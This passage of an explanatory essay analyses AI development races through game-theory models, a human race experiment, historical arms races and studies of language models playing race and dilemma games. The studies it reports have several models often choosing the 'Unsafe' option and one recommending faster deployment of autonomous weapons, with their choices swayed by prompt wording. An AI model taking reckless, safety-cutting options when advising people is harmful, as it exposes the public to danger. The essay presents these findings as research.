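| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
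|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Each then thinks it has an even chance of winning, and doesn't want to win with an unsafe AI. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by taking risks. If both teams' capabilities are public, a weak team may see that it is too far behind to win and stop competing, but two strong teams may see that they are level and take more risks. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them secret in some rows of the table, but safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and risk-taking matters as much as skill.

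Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the result also depends on how much luck affects who wins, which matters less as m rises. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities make the race more dangerous than private ones if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6. When a small lead barely improves the odds of winning, states that discover they are level have no strong reason to cut corners, while a weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities may still take that risk. Armstrong and colleagues considered only the limit where m is infinite, so their warning about making capabilities public applies most strongly to races in which the slightest lead wins.

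The historical examples are less convincing. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the race to launch a satellite as a case where publicity made a close race worse. After the Soviet Union launched the first one in 1957, the Americans saw that they were only slightly behind and hurried to launch their own. The researchers treat the race to build long-range missiles as a case where secrecy did harm. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But that was largely a race to build more of an existing weapon, which the researchers elsewhere distinguish from the kind of race they model. It also involved a false boast, whereas the states in the model never misjudge a capability that is public.

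AI companies know a good deal about one another because benchmarks measure how capable their released models are, and the leaders are often only a few months apart. The smallest lead doesn't decide everything in today's market, since Anthropic grew quickly while OpenAI usually had the top model. If it did, this would be about the worst situation possible for safety. A race to AGI could be much more decisive, especially if the first company to get there could use its system to pull further ahead. The companies would also know less about each other in that race, because benchmarks published at release don't cover models still in development.

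In both models, the teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if teams could make agreements, information would also let each team base its behaviour on what it saw the other do. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any time, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Public information can therefore make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement, but still be necessary for keeping an agreement.

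What the companies reveal also matters. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its findings about capability at once, so that all of them work from the same frontier. They slow down to the pace that a common rule would have set, because nobody can get ahead and because each laboratory's research advances every other laboratory's systems, which exposes it to all of the danger that its research adds. Armstrong's teams are in the most danger when they are level, since they can still break the tie by taking fewer precautions, whereas Gan's laboratories are safest when level because any advance reaches their rivals immediately.

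Gan accepts that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals. A company that publishes its benchmark scores but not its methods does even less to end the contest, because its rivals learn how close they are and can still get ahead.

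## What do people and language models do when they play a race game?

The models of racing assume that players work out their best choice, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 paper by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports how people played a race game. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them at random, and asked each to act as a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed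 a test on the rules.

### How the race paid

Each round divided 4 points between the players in proportion to their speed, which is Tullock's rule with speed in place of spending. A Safe player lost 1 point for taking precautions. Two Safe players therefore earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock, in which each player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the other does, and both earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

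At the end, the player who had gone further received another 100 points, or each received 50 if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points, including those from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The losing player did not face this risk.

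The table shows what players can expect over a whole race if they make the same choice in every round. No group played with the 30% cap, which is there for comparison.

| | Cap 10% | Cap 30% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe against always Safe (T) | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
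| Always Safe against always Unsafe (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

Two players who are always Safe each get 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who are always Unsafe each get 68 times one minus the cap, so the Safe pair does better once the cap exceeds about 13%. Above about 51%, a player whose rival is always Safe also does better by always being Safe. With only these two strategies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cap is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups had a cap in that range.

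However, players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe round wins the race by half a step. Even with the 90% cap, that round carries only a 10% risk in a nine-round race and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. Every group therefore faced some temptation to be unsafe.

With the 90% cap, the loser could even expect more points than the winner. Suppose one player always plays Unsafe, and the other plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe after that. The second player stays half a step behind, can't suffer a setback, and expects 16.6 points in a nine-round race, while the winner expects 11.8.

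### What people did

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. But participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both caps, and their attitudes to risk, measured by offering them six gambles, did not predict how they played.

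The researchers then added the group with the 10% cap, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this group differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount (one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of the difference). But the researchers began recruiting this group later, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that account for participants' backgrounds and for their playing in pairs. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people become more careful when they face greater danger themselves.

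After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler regressions, the coefficient is about 0.86, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to 70%. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient after a round in which the player had chosen Safe is 0.61, which raises the chance to 65%. If there were no link, a coefficient that large would appear only about 0.2% of the time.

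The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is much weaker, although the paper's title comes from this claim. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead has a coefficient of −0.30, so being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.11). It also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a positive number, so players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

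The researchers chose these exploratory analyses after seeing the data. Searching through enough patterns will turn up some by chance, so the result with p = 0.048 needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it. In the preregistered regression, the effects of the rival's last choice (p = 0.057) and the player's position (p = 0.064) both fall just short of significance. That regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, which might hide some of rivals' influence on each other. The paper also cites experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which many people copied the other player's last move. The effect of the rival's choice is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

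Older experiments give some support to the idea that people gamble when they are behind. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, people in tournaments often take more risks when they have little chance of winning, or when the winner takes most of the prize. But apart from Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment, the studies they review seldom include a race over several rounds in which going faster adds to the danger.

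Even a reliable link between rivals' choices wouldn't show that one causes the other, because a rival's last move may be a response to what the player did earlier. Researchers could test for causation by secretly replacing the rival with a computer that chose Safe or Unsafe at random.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored the paper, so it was not an independent check on their experiment. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe.

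| Player | Cap 10% | Cap 60% | Cap 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the danger rose, whereas people chose it hardly less often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. Of the other two models, both from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of the first five rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, and its overall rate suggests that it almost always chose Safe under the 60% cap as well. If identical players must make the same choice in every round, this pattern earns them the most points. Under the 10% cap, Unsafe earns 61 points and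 Safe earns 59. Safe also earns 59 under the higher caps, but Unsafe earns only 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap.

People varied more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of each player's race and sorted similar races into 11 groups. People appeared in all 11 groups, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but half of its races didn't fit into any group. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares 340 different people with 60 records of the same model, and one person playing 60 times might not vary much either.

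The models also differed in what best predicted their next choice. For Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last choice. For GPT-5-nano it was the model's position in the race, and for two of the Gemini models it was the risk cap. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. A company that used such a model to make decisions could therefore change how careful it was by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

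The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with two small OpenAI models and only ten races for each combination of model, cap and number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These results can't test Han and colleagues' prediction that carelessness spreads over a wider range of risks when more teams compete, because the samples are small, there was no matching race between two companies, and the payoffs changed with the number of companies. More companies shared the same 4 points per round, but each Safe company still gave up 1 point for precautions. If all five companies were Safe, each lost 0.2 points a round.

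GPT-5-nano's choices give slight support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In these larger races, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When its instructions encouraged risk-taking, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. This may be because companies that often choose Unsafe move faster, so the leaders are mostly those that were already taking risks.

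It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. Retelling the same game as a different story could raise its rate of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. The stronger models may understand the game much better, but their choices alone don't prove it.

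### Advice for a single decision

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to recommend a choice in 1,535 dangerous situations, each based on a simple two-player game. Of these, 490 were prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, without knowing what a rival country will do. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up deployment, and Claude 4.5 Opus recommended limiting the weapons.

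In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models recommended cooperation to both sides 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the researchers removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time, so much of their cooperation depended on the description of the stakes. Some models cooperated less in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 cooperated 31% of the time in the stag hunt and 59% in the prisoner's dilemma, and Claude 4.5 Opus 70% and 98%. The payoffs in a stag hunt give players more reason to cooperate, so these models were probably responding to something other than the payoffs. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

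The researchers also added different agreements to the prompts and tested six models on all the games. Without an agreement, the models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side raised this by as much as 31 percentage points, though models may simply tend to follow recommendations. Binding contracts added as little as 3 points. In games of chicken, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and exchanging messages raised it to 26%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight.

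### From a £2 prize to an AI company

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5. An executive has far more at stake and more time to think, and must consider the law, colleagues and the company's reputation. A future experiment with larger payments could test whether the size of the stakes matters, but larger payments wouldn't make the game much more like a race in which one company's failure harms others.

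In the experiment, a setback caused by the winner's recklessness did not affect the loser's earnings. With the 90% cap, that made deliberately coming second a good strategy. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, the player who stayed half a step behind would expect only 1.7 points instead of 16.6, while the winner would still expect 11.8.

If the danger were shared, some participants might take more care because their haste could hurt a stranger, while others might see less point in being careful because a reckless rival could ruin them anyway, as in Tan's model. An experiment in which only the winner can suffer a setback can't show which response would be more common.

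Every participant had one rival and raced for the same prize, so the experiment also did not vary the amount of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. These may be sensible, but to show that competition makes people less careful, the researchers would need to compare these participants with others who developed the technology alone or raced for a smaller prize.

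The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to carry over to companies, because it also appears in experiments with quite different games. If executives copy their rivals too, companies could imitate both the shortcuts and the caution they see in each other.

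## Can developers hold back on their own if the race is repeated?

The single-round prisoner's dilemma leaves out how rivals respond over time. Real developers release one model after another, so if executives copy their rivals, as people in the race experiment tended to do, a company that rushes one release will face faster rivals on the next. The prospect of that response can give even a company that cares only about its own profit a reason to hold back.

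Suppose the two developers from the first table play the same game every period, forever. Each earns 45 a period when both hold and 25 when both rush, and one that rushes alone earns 58. A payoff one period from now is worth only a fraction δ (delta), called the discount factor, of the same payoff today. A payoff of 1 every period, starting now, is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Each developer adopts a strategy called a grim trigger, which means that it holds until the other rushes once, and then rushes for ever. If nobody breaks the pattern, each developer's payoffs are worth 45/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it gets 58 once and 25 in every later period, which is worth 58 + 25δ/(1 − δ). After multiplying both values by 1 − δ, holding is at least as good if:

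45 ≥ 58(1 − δ) + 25δ

This simplifies to δ ≥ 13/33, or about 0.4. The general condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so in the repeated game the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. If rushing alone earned 46 instead of 58, a discount factor of 0.05 would be enough.

### When cheating takes time to notice

Suppose a developer rushes in secret and its rival notices only after k periods. The cheater earns 58 in each of those periods and 25 afterwards, which is worth 58(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + 25δᵏ/(1 − δ). Holding back is worth 45/(1 − δ), so the condition for restraint is the same as before, with δᵏ in place of δ. That means δᵏ must be at least 0.4.

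| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest discount factor that sustains holding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.93 |

Companies that discount the future at an ordinary 10% a year could meet these thresholds even with a delay of almost ten years, so impatience alone is not much of an obstacle. The possibility that the game will end is a bigger problem. If there is also a 30% chance each year that the rivalry stops for good, a payoff next year is worth only 0.64 of its value today, and the longest tolerable delay falls to about two years.

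The grim trigger is also fragile, because cooperation ends permanently if a developer mistakes an ordinary release for a rushed one. A milder threat can avoid this: after a breach, both developers rush for two periods and then go back to holding. The cheater gains 13 in one period and loses 20 in each of the next two, so a discount factor of 0.45 is enough to deter cheating. Even this threat may not be fully believable, because both developers would gain by skipping the punishment, and if each expects the other to forgive a breach, the threat does little to deter one.

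### Many possible bargains

The folk theorem generalises this reasoning. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than what it could guarantee itself against the most hostile rival. In the first table, that guaranteed payoff is 25, because a developer whose rival always rushes can earn 25 by rushing too.

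Holding in every period is therefore only one possibility. The developers could also take turns rushing, or A could rush in every third period while B always holds. The second arrangement would give A an average of 49.3 and B 34, which is still better for B than a permanent race. Both rushing in every period also remains an equilibrium however patient they are, since neither gains by being the only one to hold. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the folk theorem doesn't predict whether companies will cooperate or how they will divide the benefit.

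Cooperation also requires that the developers not know which round will be the last. Suppose both know that it is the tenth. Neither can punish a breach in a later round, so both rush in the tenth. In the ninth round, they know that both will rush next, whatever they do now, so they rush in the ninth as well. The same argument applies to every earlier round. As Abraham and colleagues note, the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds is mutual defection throughout.

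### When AGI could end the game

The arrival of AGI could be such a last round, but nobody knows when it will come. Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot model of two countries to repeated rounds with an uncertain end. In every round, each country decides whether to accelerate, and AGI arrives with probability 1 − p. If it arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of the one-shot model, which are A for coming first, B for coming second, and a loss of c to both if either accelerated. If AGI does not arrive, each country earns something from its existing AI and plays again. It earns C if both hold, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

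If both countries use the grim trigger, neither gains by breaking it as long as:

c + (C − D) × p/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is the harm from starting a race, which is the added danger and the interim earnings lost by racing, over the p/(1 − p) rounds the countries can expect to play before AGI arrives. The right side is the gain from moving first, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and one round of higher earnings if it doesn't.

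In the earlier example, accelerating alone was worth 16 in extra chances of winning, and c was 10. Suppose interim earnings are zero. A country that breaks the agreement ends up 6 better off if AGI arrives at once. If AGI doesn't arrive, both countries race from then on, and the country that broke the agreement ends up 10 worse off. It should therefore keep the agreement if 10p is greater than 6(1 − p), which requires the chance of AGI in any one round to be below 62.5%. The one-shot game with the same numbers was a prisoner's dilemma, so here repetition is enough to sustain cooperation.

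Slow detection makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. If a breach stays secret for k rounds, restraint can last only if pᵏ is above 0.375, where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the countries can tolerate a delay of up to nine rounds, but with a 30% chance they can tolerate only two.

These results depend on countries responding to each other. In another version of the model, each country chooses one pace at the start and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, multiplied by (1 − p)/p, is less than C − F. With the same numbers and no interim earnings, this condition is never met. For joint restraint to be an equilibrium, a country that accelerated alone would have to earn less in the meantime than one that held back.

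Abraham and colleagues point out that when AGI is far off, cooperation requires only that joint restraint earn more in the meantime (C) than joint racing (D). But if racing makes the whole market grow faster, D may exceed C, and a long wait for AGI then makes restraint harder. Suppose D exceeds C by 1 per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The countries can expect nine rounds before it arrives, so a permanent race would earn each of them an extra 9, which almost offsets the danger of 10.

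The model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, but it would more plausibly rise as the technology improves. With zero interim earnings, the grim trigger would fail once the chance passed 62.5% and stayed there. If both countries foresaw this, they would expect a race from that point on regardless of what they had done earlier, and cooperation would unravel as it does with a known last round. Developers who believe AGI is far off but expect clear signs before it arrives may therefore find it harder to cooperate than those who have no idea when it will come.

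### Two companies and a line they should not cross

In the models so far, a player either rushes or holds back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let companies choose any speed at any moment. They wrote the paper after several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, to study when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them.

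Each company's speed can be anything from 0, which means pausing, to 1, which means racing. Its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control AI and institutions prepare for it. There is no danger while neither company's capability exceeds the level of safety. Once the leading company passes that level, a disaster could happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety.

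Until a disaster happens, each unit of progress a company makes raises its profit by α (alpha), and each unit its rival makes lowers the company's profit by β (beta). Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so equal progress benefits both.

Suppose both companies start level with each other and with safety, and each currently earns a profit of 1 a year. If they pace, they both move at speed g and stay exactly level with safety. Profit then grows at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger. If they discount the future at a rate r, each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race instead, profit grows at the full α − β, but a disaster threatens at some hazard rate h. Each company is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if:

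r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + h

The discount rate cancels out, leaving h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the hazard must be at least 0.1 a year. Profits grow by 10% a year with pacing and 20% with racing, so the hazard must offset at least the extra 10 percentage points of growth. If the hazard changes during the race, h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

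A hazard of 0.1 is very high, since it means a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 and r is 0.3. Each company is then worth 6.7 if both race and 5 if both pace, so both prefer to race, even though this brings a 39% chance of disaster within ten years and certain disaster eventually. This is a deadlock, as defined earlier. The calculation includes only the companies' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

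### Three levels of danger

Pacing can fail even when it would leave both companies better off, if either could gain by abandoning it. Whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium is therefore a separate question from which is better for both, and Fudenberg and Koh prove when each is an equilibrium.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
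| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison above. A company can always secure at least the value of joint racing by choosing to race, because its rival can't go any faster, so it won't accept a permanent slowdown that is worth less. If pacing is worth more, a grim trigger can support it in the middle range. Under this strategy, both companies pace until one departs from the agreed speed, and then both race for ever.

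The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the danger until the rival catches up. When both companies slow down, each also recovers (1 − g)β because its rival makes less progress. A leader that slows down alone doesn't recover this amount, so the danger must be greater to make slowing down worthwhile.

In the middle range of danger, the companies are in a stag hunt. This version has no prisoner's dilemma at any level of danger, because a company immediately sees its rival speed up and can match it before the rival gains a lead. This is equivalent to a grim trigger strategy with no detection delay.

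The top range is less reassuring than it looks, because racing is ruled out there only by Fudenberg and Koh's requirement that each company's plan make sense from every position, including one where it is ahead. Without this requirement, racing from a level start can be an equilibrium at any hazard, as Tan's suicide region suggested. If two level companies are racing, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other still determines how far ahead of safety the most capable AI is. A leader can reduce the danger by waiting, but a company that is exactly level has to believe that its rival will respond if it slows down.

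Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on where the companies start. If AI is already ahead of safety, they have to pause and wait for safety to catch up, while the existing systems remain dangerous. Suppose r is 0.3 and the hazard is a constant 0.2 whenever AI is ahead. Two evenly matched companies would pause if safety needed less than about 1.6 years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would do better to race forever. Restraint is therefore easier to establish before AI gets far ahead of safety.

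The companies can also cooperate in a way that is worse for safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the discount rate r plus the hazard is less than α, the companies can take turns developing AI at full speed. Each company then earns more than it would by pacing, despite the added danger. A discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15 meet these conditions in the example. An agreement that suits both companies might therefore leave the public at risk of disaster.

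### Faster safety progress and more patient companies

When safety advances faster, companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1, so a constant hazard of 0.12 would be above both cutoffs instead of between them. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as AI moves ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing company, because the gap grows so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

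Greater patience doesn't change the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises during the race, more patient companies give more weight to the later, more dangerous years, which raises the effective hazard and makes pacing easier to sustain.

The paper also considers all equilibria in which companies respond to the full history of play, not just the current position. It proves that racing is the only outcome at low hazards from a level start, provided the companies discount the future heavily enough. In the example, r plus the effective hazard would have to exceed 1.7, far above any ordinary discount rate. Companies as patient as real ones might therefore find an alternative to racing even when the hazard is low.

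Another result limits the chance of disaster by any given date in equilibrium. It holds when r is greater than α, safety advances at more than half of racing speed, and both companies start level with safety. A company that pauses has some protection, because its rival also loses everything in a disaster and so has its own reason to be careful. Pausing therefore guarantees the company a minimum profit, and a path so dangerous that the companies would earn less cannot be an equilibrium. But in the lower two ranges racing is itself an equilibrium, so the limit there cannot be lower than the risk from racing, and the result can rule out paths only in the top range.

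### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not find out about a burst of progress for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, between developing a model and releasing it. They assume that profit and danger both come from released models, and that rivals can't see unreleased ones.

A company that breaks a pacing agreement can race in secret for a time L before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − g)L. Both then race at the same speed, so the cheater keeps this lead until a disaster happens. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cheater's advantage ends as soon as its rival responds. The table gives the longest L at which pacing can last, calculated from the paper's formula for a constant hazard with g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3.

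| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.7 years |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

If the hazard is 0.15 and the lag is two years, both companies would prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. So the prisoner's dilemma comes back when companies can hide their progress. A lag of six months would have this effect only if the hazard were between 0.1 and about 0.115. These numbers are invented, though, and secrecy could matter much more with a different α or β.

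Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Each company has a selfish reason to accept inspection, because if both are inspected, they can reach an agreement that is worth more to both. But inspection would not help if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, because the companies would not want to pace themselves.

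Better information can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers companies that can stop developing AI but can't start again. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to the danger, so each wants to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If they learn of each other's decisions very slowly, both racing forever may be an equilibrium. If they learn fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, although they go somewhat further than they would if each saw the other's decision at once.

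At intermediate speeds, faster news can do harm if each company also suspects that its rival will never stop. It lets a company that stops first show its rival sooner, which encourages the rival to follow. But it also reduces what a company loses by waiting for confirmation, which can destroy an agreement to stop at the same moment. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, even if a large one would make them better. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company that has slowed down can speed up again, so trying a slowdown is less risky. A limit on the speed of training would be closer to this model, while a pause that requires a company to dismiss its researchers would be closer to *Racing to Ruin*.

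### Costs, a third company and disagreement

Fudenberg and Koh assume that faster development costs nothing. If racing costs money, pacing becomes more attractive. Suppose racing uses up a fifth of each company's profit, pacing adds no cost, and r is 0.3. The hazard at which both companies prefer pacing then falls from 0.1 to 0.06. If racing used up more than half their profit, they would prefer pacing even with no danger. The wasteful spending described earlier could therefore help companies agree to slow down, if they can see each other's speed.

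Measuring that speed is probably easier than measuring safety. In the model, both companies know exactly how far safety has advanced and how dangerous it is to go beyond it. Real developers can test capability, but they have no accepted measure of how much capability their safety methods can support. A company could claim to be within that limit when its rival thinks it is well past, and under a grim trigger an honest disagreement would look the same as a breach.

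A third company could also undermine an agreement. In the contest behind the first table, three developers would each earn 28.3 if they all held and 8.3 if they all rushed, while one that rushed alone would earn 46.4. The discount factor needed for a grim trigger to sustain restraint rises from 0.4 with two developers to about 0.48 with three, because a developer that cheats now takes customers from two rivals. In the pacing model, a third company determined to race would eventually pass the others and set the level of danger for everyone. The other two would then lose profit by slowing down without becoming any safer.

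These are extensions of the models, not results from the papers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two companies, and Abraham and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. *Racing to Ruin* comes closest, noting that its limit on how far companies go can be extended to any number of companies if they see each other stop at once.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argues that more rivals could even reduce the temptation to cut safety. In his single-round model, players choose how tightly to restrict a technology, and the least restricted version determines the chance of a catastrophe that ruins them all. With more players, a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins. But by his formula, a third player reduces the temptation only if the player most eager to win values winning less than it fears a catastrophe. If that player values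 winning twice as much as it fears a catastrophe, a third player increases the temptation by about 7%.

Polborn also allows players to value winning differently, and finds that the most reckless player alone determines how much restraint the group can sustain. Something similar should happen in the pacing model if companies disagree about the danger. Suppose one company puts the hazard at 0.05 and the other at 0.2. With r at 0.3, the first expects racing to be worth 6.7 and pacing 5, so it races. Pacing can last only if even the more optimistic company puts the hazard at 0.1 or more. Fudenberg and Koh have not proved this, because the companies in both their papers agree on the hazard.

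One version of *Racing to Ruin* examines what happens when each company thinks its rival might never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both companies would have been willing to stop. When trust is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop will probably do so, and the chance that they race forever shrinks roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is the kind that never stops.

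## How were earlier arms races and costly business rivalries slowed?

Some governments and industries have stopped spending just to offset a rival's spending, usually after a treaty or law limited something everyone could see. They had to solve practical problems that the models of repeated play mostly assume away, such as how to detect cheating and whether to punish it.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, wrote an early mathematical model of arms races just after the First World War. In his model, a country builds faster when its rival has more arms and when it has a grievance against that rival. It builds more slowly when its own arms are already a heavy burden:

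yearly change in own arms = reaction × rival's arms − cost × own arms + grievance

The race comes to rest when neither side's arms are changing. If the two countries are identical, each then holds grievance/(cost − reaction).

| Grievance | Cost | A's reaction | B's reaction | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
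| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

With a cost of 1, grievance alone would lead each country to hold 1 unit. But each unit provokes another 0.9 on the other side, which provokes 0.81 in return, and so on, until each holds 10. If both cut their reaction from 0.9 to 0.5, each settles at 2 units. If only A cuts its reaction, it still gets most of the saving but ends up somewhat weaker than B.

If reaction is greater than cost, the race never settles. With a reaction of 1.2, a cost of 1 and any grievance, both countries keep building faster and faster. If they have goodwill, represented by a grievance of −1, the result depends on where they start. They will disarm completely if each starts with 4 units, but will race without limit if each starts with 6.

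The political scientist James Fearon points out that the states in Richardson's model react automatically rather than choose. The model therefore can't explain why two governments would sign a treaty. It also fits AI companies imperfectly because their chips, unlike weapons, earn revenue, which makes cost less of a restraint.

### When defence looks like attack

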